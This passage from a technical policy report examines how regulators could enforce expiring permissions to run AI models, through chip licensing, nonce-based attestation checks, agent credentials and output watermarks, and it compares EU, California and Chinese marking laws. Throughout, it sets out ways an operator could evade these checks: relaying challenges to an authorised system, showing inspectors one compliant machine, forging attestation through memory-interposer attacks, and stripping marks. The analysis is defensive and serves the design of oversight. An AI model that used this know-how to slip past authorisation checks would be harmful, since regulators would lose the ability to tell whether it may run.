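Whoever signs the licences can stop every chip that needs them. A government could withhold them from a political opponent or a foreign competitor as easily as from a company whose permission has ended. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares such worries with the reaction to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which had a built-in way for US agencies to listen to calls. Fears about privacy and security flaws kept the chip from being widely used.

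Unlike the Clipper chip, offline licensing doesn't require anyone to see what a chip is computing, but it still gives the licensor a great deal of power. Requiring signatures from several authorities helps. With three authorities, a licence could require signatures from any two, so that no single authority can block it and a thief would need more than one stolen key to forge it. If all three had to sign, any one of them could shut down every chip by refusing.

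A missed licence delivery, like a missed daily watermark key, can stop an honest operator whose permission is still valid. Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip to avoid interruptions, but every spare licence lets a dishonest operator run for another 6.8 days after the deadline. False alarms from tamper sensors can also interrupt honest operators of large systems. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one that day.

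Chips that companies have already bought are harder to control. A firmware update could add licensing to some of them, but the owner has to install it and has little reason to. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and that manufacturers could make the warranty depend on it. An owner who keeps the old firmware and needs neither new chips nor a warranty could ignore the incentives. The number of chips without licensing also grows with every year of delay.

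In the July case, the most serious objection is that the licence authorises a chip, not a model. If the company also has permission to run another model until December, its chips will keep receiving licences, and it can run the expired model on them. It could also move the expired model to rented chips with valid licences. If the regulator stopped licensing the company's chips, the authorised model would shut down too.

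The regulator could add the hash of the authorised weights to each licence. The chip would then have to check which weights it was running, whereas in Petrie's design it only counts clock cycles.

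## How could a checker tell whether a running system is still authorised?

A licensed chip stops when its allowance runs out, but while it works, outsiders cannot tell which model it is running. An inspector who connects to a company's service on 10 July 2027 needs to check this, as does a customer's software before it sends any data. The regulator can give the company a credential that contains the operator's name, the hash of the model's weights, the permitted uses, the validity period (1 January to 30 June 2027), and a public key. The system keeps the matching private key.

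### The check, step by step

A full live check has six steps:

1. The verifier sends the system a nonce, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The system signs the nonce and the verifier's name with its private key. It returns the signature and the credential.
3. The verifier tests this signature with the public key in the credential. It then tests the issuer's signature on the credential and looks for the issuer on its list of trusted issuers.
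4. The verifier compares the credential's dates with its own clock and asks the issuer whether it has revoked the credential.
5. The verifier checks the scope, meaning whether the permission covers what the system is about to do.
6. The verifier requests an attestation, which is a report signed by the hardware on the software it is running, and compares it with the hash in the credential.

The company fails at step 4. It could replay a reply it recorded in June, but the credential in that reply still expires on 30 June.

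Without the nonce, an operator that never had a permission could record the replies of a competitor with a valid credential and play them back to its own customers. A recorded reply contains an old nonce, so the verifier rejects it. The nonce has to be long, because 10,000 recorded replies could cover every possible four-digit nonce. With a 128-bit nonce, even a billion recorded replies would have only about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of including the right one. *AgentDID* (2026) describes such an exchange between two AI systems. Its verifier also confirms that the credential belongs to the system that replied, so a thief cannot use a stolen one.

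A system could sign the current time instead of a nonce. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* explains that timestamps require roughly synchronised clocks, while a nonce requires an extra exchange of messages and a verifier that remembers the number it sent. A third method is to broadcast a new period number to all participants at intervals. An attacker who can tamper with the broadcasts could keep the participants in one period forever, and an operator whose permission is about to end would have a reason to do this.

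The check also has to cover connections that stay open. A credential that expires at the end of June will pass if a customer connects at 23:55 on 30 June, but the conversation may continue into July. The verifier should therefore compare the expiry time with the time of each request.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who somebody is, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. The company in July can still authenticate itself. Permission to run a system also differs from permission for each action it takes. A company may have permission to run an agent that books travel, while the agent still needs a customer's permission to spend money. Steps 1 to 4 would not reveal a purchase that the customer had never approved.

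### Tying the credential to the model

The first five steps show that somebody has the private key, but not which model is answering. The company could keep the key on one computer and run a different model on another.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how attestation works in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor. The hardware records which software is running there and signs the record with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret inside the chip. The chip's manufacturer vouches for that key through a chain of certificates, so a verifier can confirm that the record comes from a genuine chip.

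To cover the model as well, the program in the environment would have to hash the weights before loading them and include the hash in the report. The IETF's architecture allows a report to contain values much older than its signature. If the program hashed the weights in June and the company replaced them in July, a newly signed report could still show the June hash. The program therefore has to compute a new hash whenever it loads new weights.

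The private key should also be tied to the hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that secure hardware create a separate key pair for each service an AI agent uses, then produce an attestation that includes the service's nonce. The service issues a short-lived access token only after checking the attestation, the approving person's signature and the agent's mandate, which sets out what the agent may do. The credential becomes invalid when the mandate expires or a later attestation fails.

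### The relay problem

Suppose the company's expired system receives the inspector's nonce on 10 July and forwards it to a system whose credential runs until December. The second system signs the nonce, and the company returns the reply to the inspector. The reply is fresh and the signature is genuine, so the company passes the first five steps using somebody else's credential.

The second system's operator may not know that it is helping, because the company could pretend to offer it a service and present the inspector's nonce as its own challenge. Step 2 prevents this because the second system signs the name of whoever appears to have sent the challenge, so the inspector sees the wrong name. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) gives agents' credentials an optional field for the same purpose. If the field names one verifier, all others must reject the credential, but any verifier may accept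 a credential whose field is empty.

Naming the verifier does not help if the second operator is an accomplice or if the company owns both systems. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that people could lend an AI system's ID to others, but suggest that users may hesitate because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. That risk would do little to deter a company from sharing an ID between its own systems.

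Attestation alone does not solve the problem either, because the company can forward a genuine report from the authorised machine along with the signature. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a valid identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. The verifier has to confirm that the credential, the report and the connection all belong to the same machine.

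The authorised program can create the connection's encryption key inside the isolated environment and include the key's hash in the attestation report. The inspector then encrypts each question so that only that program can read it. The company's expired system can pass the encrypted messages along, but it cannot read the questions or insert its own answers.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses another test, for a design in which one program receives the request and another produces the report. Two environments on the same machine can derive the same secret key from the hardware, so one encrypts the nonce with its key and the other tries to decrypt it. If the company has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails.

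The company can still easily evade these checks by keeping one authorised machine for inspectors and serving its customers from others that run the expired model. The inspector would correctly find that the first machine is authorised, but no customer uses it. To prevent this, customers' software would have to run the check on every connection, or inspectors would have to connect unannounced as ordinary customers.

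Attestation also depends on the company being unable to break into its own hardware. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Sakurai explains that an attacker can use such a device to extract the attestation key from two of Intel's designs, SGX and TDX, and forge reports. Preventing the attacks requires changes to the processor, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for those changes.

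Sakurai's alternative is to prove who guards the machine. The organisation that manages it signs a certificate for the chip's unique number, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence, so evidence from another machine fails. In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the chip's manufacturer.

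The design assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. In the July case the company is the attacker, so a certificate from the company would be worthless. The regulator would have to require the company to run the model on machines guarded by an independent cloud provider.

### Identities for AI agents

Most work on live credentials concerns AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, for example by booking travel or changing files. The credentials usually state whom an agent acts for and what it may access. Applying this work to a regulator's permission to run a model is an extrapolation.

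Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each instance of a system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID contains a unique identifier and other information, such as safety documents or a record of incidents, and could include a permission with an expiry date. To rely on an ID, a verifier has to trust its author and know that the claimed author wrote it, that nobody has altered it and that it belongs to the instance in question. The relay attack violates the last condition.

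Chan and colleagues' design suits AI providers that run systems for customers. They leave open how people who run their own models, as the company does, would get IDs. They recommend only limited experiments and think services should still admit systems without IDs.

South and colleagues propose a form of delegation that lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions. They build on OAuth 2.0, which lets an app read somebody's calendar without their password, and on OpenID Connect, a login standard that extends it. In the July case, a customer's delegation could remain valid after the regulator's permission had ended, so a verifier would have to check both.

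These standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the tools it uses, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation. They work less well between organisations or when an agent keeps running for hours after its user has left. An agent's identity is often just a client ID, and some servers give one to any program that registers, without linking it to a person or company. By October 2025, Microsoft, Okta and other vendors were introducing identity products for agents, but these could barely work together.

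In the Internet-Draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) combine existing standards. They come from companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. Under their proposal, every agent credential must have an explicit expiry time and should be short-lived. The language model must never have access to the credentials, because a malicious prompt could make it reveal them. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the issuer can check the agent's software and hardware, for example with an attestation. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

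Two other drafts cover parts of the same process. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from Anthropic, gives each agent on a shared platform an identifier that the platform never reassigns. The IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026) describes how a machine can get a nonce from a certificate authority and use it to add a fresh attestation to its certificate request. A regulator could use this method to check the company's model at every renewal.

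The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how organisations should identify agents and issue, update and revoke their keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's planned project will initially cover agents within businesses and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind of system an inspector in July would be dealing with.

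Organisations already use several of the necessary parts. OAuth is widespread, and Kasselman and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs short-lived identities, as widely deployed and mature. Cloud providers offer machines that support attestation. But by late 2026, nobody had published a description of a deployed system that combines these parts to check whether a regulator permits a model to run.

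Agent credentials also have no widely trusted issuer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this with website encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. It suggests that a government-funded standards body could create a similar service for agents. The regulator would be the natural issuer of permits to run a model, but verifiers in other countries would still need to know and trust its key.

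### How long should a credential last?

If a regulator withdraws a company's permission to run a system and refuses to renew its credential, a verifier that does not check for revocation will still accept the existing credential until it expires. If the withdrawal is equally likely at any moment in the validity period, the verifier will keep accepting the credential for an average of half that period after the withdrawal. That is 45 days for a 90-day credential and 12 hours for a one-day credential.

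Short validity periods make lawful operators more dependent on the issuer. If operators renew at the last moment and their renewal times are spread evenly, the share of systems that an issuer outage stops equals the outage's length divided by the validity period. The table shows the effect of a six-hour outage.

| Validity period | Average time a withdrawn system stays accepted | Lawful systems stopped by a six-hour outage |
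|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 4% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 25% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | All |

Operators can protect themselves against outages by renewing credentials early. If a credential lasts *V* hours and the operator renews it when *r* hours remain, the system can keep running through any outage shorter than *r* hours. But if the system's authorisation is withdrawn, its credential will still have between *r* and *V* hours left, or (*V* + *r*)/2 on average. For a 24-hour credential, renewing every 12 hours instead of at expiry raises that average from 12 to 18 hours. A regulator that wants lawful systems to keep running through a full day's outage must therefore let withdrawn ones run for at least a day.

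Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation and say that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials. Automatic renewal prevents failures caused by forgotten renewals, but it cannot help when the issuer is offline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that frequent renewal is poorly suited to long-running agents.

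A daily credential seems a reasonable choice for the July case if the operator renews it every 12 hours and the issuer has backup servers. A verifier in a high-risk setting, such as a bank, could also check for revocation. This removes most of the delay, but the verifier then depends on the issuer too, and has to decide in advance whether to accept or refuse systems when the issuer can't be reached.

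The planned deadline requires no revocation check, because the regulator knows the date from the start. The regulator only has to make sure no credential is valid past midnight on 30 June. Otherwise, a 24-hour credential issued at 6 p.m. that day would remain valid until 6 p.m. on 1 July.

An issuer can also notify services of a revocation instead of waiting for them to ask. *Agent Authenticator* does this with the OpenID Shared Signals standard. When a company's login system revokes an agent's access, the authenticator destroys the agent's keys. A dishonest operator could block the notice from reaching its own machine, so verifiers should receive it too.

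The issuer also has to decide what triggers a revocation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists causes such as a leaked credential, abnormal behaviour and a change of prompt or model. A change of model would matter if the company fine-tuned its approved model in March. The paper also gives each agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired), so the issuer can end an agent's access without deleting its record. A regulator needs those records because somebody may ask in August whether a system was authorised in May.

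Revocation is more complicated when agents pass tasks to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a method that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This is sensible for access to a customer's files but would be wrong for permission to run, since an expired model should stop even if customers still want to use it.

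### Checking texts instead of the system

Sometimes the verifier has only texts, as when a platform searches its posts for output from expired systems. Few of the texts will come from such systems, so even with a small false positive rate, most of the flagged texts can be false alarms.

Suppose a platform checks a million texts, of which 100 come from expired systems. Its detector correctly flags 90 per cent of those, or 90 texts. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged texts, or about 8 per cent, come from expired systems.

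The next table compares this with stricter thresholds. The last column shows how long texts have to be for the detector to find 90 per cent of the marked ones, using the earlier example of a watermark in which 65 per cent of tokens are green.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 210 |
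| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 335 |
| 1 in a million | 90 | 1 | 99% | 400 |

A stricter threshold that reduces false positives by a factor of 1,000 requires a text only about twice as long. A verifier that has to try 365 daily keys needs about 550 tokens to keep the combined false positive rate at 1 in a million.

These calculations assume that the texts still carry a watermark showing that the permission had expired. If half of the 100 texts from expired systems have lost their watermark, the strictest detector finds only 45 of the 100, though almost all its alarms are still right. Texts marked with an old June key also produce no alarm.

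A verifier can learn more by grouping texts from the same operator. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a lawful operator has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of getting three or more false alarms in 100 texts, if the false alarms are independent. Texts that share standard phrases may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, so the verifier should exclude near-duplicates. Several alarms would justify a live check on that operator's system.

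### What each result means

An alarm from a text and a failed live check justify different conclusions, and what a failed check justifies also depends on how it failed. The table assumes that the live check includes all six steps. If the issuer does not answer the revocation check, the result is unknown and the verifier should not record it as valid.

| Result | From a live check | From a text or file found later |
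|---|---|---|
| Valid | The system that answered is authorised now for the stated model and uses. Other machines of the same operator may not be. | With a trusted timestamp, a credential shows that the signer had permission when it signed. A watermark alone is weaker evidence, because somebody may have forged it or used an old key. |
| Expired | The system has not shown a current permission. The verifier should refuse it and ask the issuer whether a renewal is late. | The output is legitimate if reliable evidence dates it to the authorised period. Without such evidence, the verifier cannot tell. |
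| Revoked | The issuer has withdrawn the permission, so the verifier should refuse the system. | The verifier needs the date of the output and the reason for the revocation. A stolen key can cast doubt on earlier output too. |
| Invalid | A signature, nonce or hash does not match. The verifier should refuse the system, but the cause may be an attack or a fault. | Somebody may have altered or forged the item, or software may have damaged it. The result does not show whether the system was authorised. |
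| No mark | The verifier can refuse the system if its rules require a credential. The system may still have a permission that it failed to present. | The verifier can conclude nothing about authorisation. A person may have written the text, or somebody may have removed the mark. |

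## What do laws require of marks, and do any of them expire?

By late 2026, the EU, California and China all required AI providers to put machine-readable marks on at least some of their systems' output. These rules are meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, not to show whether a system is authorised. The EU's AI Act also provides for certificates that expire, but these cover certain high-risk systems and are not linked to the marks on output.

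### The EU's duty to mark output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. This applies whether or not the system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially change the user's input, are exempt.

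Providers must make the marking "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* cites a legal commentary under which providers must use the best methods reasonably available but need not guarantee a result. A provider can therefore comply by using a text watermark even if another language model could remove it by rewriting the text.

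The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus had come into force six days earlier. It gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market before 2 August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The extension depends on when the provider launched the system, not when the system generated the content, so an unmarked image from October 2026 may be lawful if it came from an older system.

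A provider that breaks Article 50(2) risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The article does not prohibit anyone else from removing the mark.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50(2) doesn't name a technique, so independent experts drew up the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which providers can choose to sign. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission's list later showed 95 signatories for the part on marking and 192 for the part on visible labels, with many organisations in both. The signatories for marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs.

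Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and the European Commission says that national authorities will assess these individually.

Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the Code generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is sufficient. According to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, the two main layers are digitally signed metadata that records whether the content is AI-generated and an imperceptible watermark. Signatories may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output. The Code doesn't name C2PA's Content Credentials, but IPTC considers them the only technology that meets the metadata requirements.

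Signatories must also time-stamp the metadata "on systems where time information is available". This is the closest the EU's marking rules come to dating AI output. However, the sentence does not mention an outside time-stamping authority, so a provider might use its own clock, which it could set back. The timestamp is also lost if someone copies a chat answer as plain text, which removes the metadata and leaves only the watermark.

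Texts of fewer than 200 tokens need no watermark. The limit is sensible because the text in the earlier green-list example needed about 180 tokens to reach the usual threshold.

Signatories agree to preserve existing metadata marks, where feasible, when a user feeds marked material into their systems. Their terms must also forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata from AI-generated content. This prohibition binds only people who have accepted the terms, which someone who downloads a marked picture from a website has not done.

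The Code also requires signatories to offer a free way to detect their marks. This can be a public specification, software or an online service. IPTC describes the detection method as a system for the public, but Anthropic and OpenAI limit their text detectors to approved applicants.

Someone who finds a text of unknown origin currently has to try each provider's detector. If 20 detectors each had an independent false positive rate of 1 per cent, at least one would wrongly flag about 18 per cent of unmarked texts. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt either a common standard for directing queries to the right detector or a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. Either would save work and reduce false alarms, but a signpost that is easy to read may also be easy to remove or copy.

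### Certificates with a maximum term

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are its closest equivalent to an expiring authorisation. These systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

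For most of the listed purposes, the provider assesses its own system and receives no certificate. The exception is biometrics, where an independent assessor called a notified body takes part if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards or prefers an outside assessment. Products are assessed under their own safety laws, which often involve a notified body too. A general-purpose language model with no high-risk use, like the company's in the July case, needs no such certificate.

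Under Article 44 as adopted in 2024, a certificate from a notified body is valid for the period it states, up to four years for the listed purposes and five for regulated products. The notified body can extend it repeatedly, for up to the same maximum each time, but only after reassessing the system. It can also suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time.

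However, a certificate of conformity concerns whether a system meets the Act's requirements, not whether it may run. A provider's duty to have one arises when it puts the system on the market or into service. Article 44 doesn't order anyone to switch off copies already in use when the certificate expires, so an expired certificate is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that an operator is breaking the law.

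High-risk systems must also carry the CE marking, which manufacturers put on many products sold in the EU. For a system supplied digitally, Article 48 provides for a digital marking that people can easily access through the system's interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE".

Article 48 does not require this marking to include the certificate's number, its expiry date or any sign that the notified body has withdrawn it. A machine therefore cannot read the certificate's status from the marking unless the provider chooses to link the code to that information. The Act also does not require a digital signature on the marking, so a copy would look the same as a genuine one.

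The expiry date is recorded separately, in an EU database. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of systems for most of the listed purposes must register them there. Each entry includes the type, number and expiry date of any certificate, and the system's status, such as "on the market" or "recalled". Most of the database is meant to be public and machine-readable, so a checker's software could look up the expiry date if it could identify the system.

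This resembles the public register proposed earlier for permission numbers, but it has two weaknesses as a check on authorisation. The provider must keep its entry up to date, but may have the most to lose from recording a withdrawal. The public also cannot see entries for biometric systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, which are among the few systems that may need a notified body.

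None of this was compulsory in 2026. The high-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. Even if the company's model were high-risk, the Act would not yet require a certificate in July 2027.

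### California

California's law asks for a more informative mark than Article 50(2) does. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) (SB 942) requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. It has to convey, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
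- a unique identifier.

A later law, AB 853, moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. On 30 September, a third law, SB 1000, changed the Act again with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the changes. The disclosure must still include the four items, but it must now also show whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with, and must work with widely recognised industry standards. The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, and SB 1000 removed that threshold.

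Together with a public register of permissions, these fields would give a verifier much of what it needs to infer that a system was unauthorised. But California has no such register, and the required fields name the provider that made the system rather than the customer that runs it. If several licensees use the same version under licences that end on different dates, a verifier can't tell them apart unless the provider includes the licensee's identity in the identifier. The provider also fills in the date field.

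The company's text answers would carry no disclosure, because California's duty covers only images, video and audio. According to the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the EU group that worked on marking described the European rules as aligned with California's. The two sets of rules are broadly aligned on images, but not on text.

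California's SB 942 also connects marks to permission, but in the opposite direction from the July case. It required a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer had modified the system so that it could no longer include the disclosure, and the customer then had to stop using the system. The loss of the mark therefore ended the permission, whereas an expiring mark is supposed to show that a permission has ended for some other reason.

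This duty to revoke lasted less than two months. Under SB 1000, the provider has 72 hours either to end the licence or to notify the customer of the breach. After a notice, the customer has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and must tell the provider which it did. If the customer doesn't report back, or its report shows that it did neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. An unmarked system could lawfully keep running for up to seven days after the provider learned of the breach.

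The provider is required to act only on what it knows, and need not monitor or investigate its customers. A customer that quietly disables the disclosure may therefore keep its licence indefinitely. The law also does not require any technical means of enforcing a revocation.

SB 1000 also changed the free tool that providers must offer from an "AI detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool". Users can upload a file or give a web address, and the tool reports what it finds. Providers may direct users to another organisation's tool and may limit access to prevent malicious use.

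California's SB 1000 removed the duty to offer users a visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis written before the bill passed, reports that the sponsor, Senator Becker, worried that visible labels make people assume anything without a label is authentic. He also admitted that some marking methods were not yet robust against spoofing, compression or added noise.

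From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users to detect and display provenance data that meets recognised standards. It also bars them from knowingly stripping this data where keeping it is technically feasible, which could help with one of the most common ways that files lose their credentials. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. AB 853 doesn't penalise an ordinary user who removes credentials by taking a screenshot.

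From the same date, websites that offer models for download must not knowingly provide a system that does not place the required disclosures. A system that complies when downloaded may still produce unmarked output, because whoever runs the model can usually switch off a disclosure that separate software adds.

### China

Four Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. They require visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in the metadata of files that contain generated text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The measures encourage providers to add digital watermarks but do not require them.

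The standard defines the hidden label as a record with seven fields. One records whether the content is AI-generated, may be, or is suspected to be. Two identify the company that generated the content and the number it assigned to that item. Two more identify the platform that distributes the content and the platform's own number for it. The last two are reserved for security information, which could help a checker detect changes to the label.

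There is no separate field for a date, a model version or an expiry. A provider could include the date in the item's number, but a checker would have to know how that provider builds its numbers. The provider could also look the number up in its own records, if it kept any.

China gives platforms a larger role in labeling than the EU does. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files. If they find a hidden label, they must tell the public that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares the content AI-generated, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but they detect other signs of AI generation, they label it as suspected AI-generated content. A stripped file may still get a warning, but the warning can't restore the producer's name or the item's number.

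China also has the broadest ban on tampering. No organisation or person may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or provide tools that help others do so. Unlike the rules in the EU and California, the ban covers ordinary users and forgers. The measures leave penalties to other laws.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What carries the mark | Date required? | What expires? | Who can check? | Penalty for removal |
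|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 50(2) and the Code | AI-generated audio, images, video and text | Not in the Act; the Code asks for time-stamped metadata where possible | Nothing | Under the Code, users of a free detector, though access to some text detectors is limited | None for users in Article 50(2); the Code relies on providers' terms |
| EU: Articles 44 and 48 | High-risk systems, with the CE marking | Not in the marking | Notified bodies' certificates, after at most four or five years | Anyone can see the marking; the expiry date is in a database, part of which is closed | None specific to removal in these articles |
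| California: SB 942, AB 853 and SB 1000 | AI-generated images, video and audio | Yes, time and date of creation or alteration | Nothing; a provider may end a licence if the customer disables marking | Anyone, with the provider's free tool | From 2027, $5,000 per violation for large platforms that knowingly strip marks |
| China: 2025 measures | Files with AI-generated content, including text | No | Nothing | Anyone who can read the metadata; platforms must | Depends on other laws |

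None of these rules requires a mark on output to stop working on a set date, or to state that the system has permission to run, who granted the permission or when it ends. On 10 July, the company could mark every answer as the EU, California and China require and still be running its model without permission.
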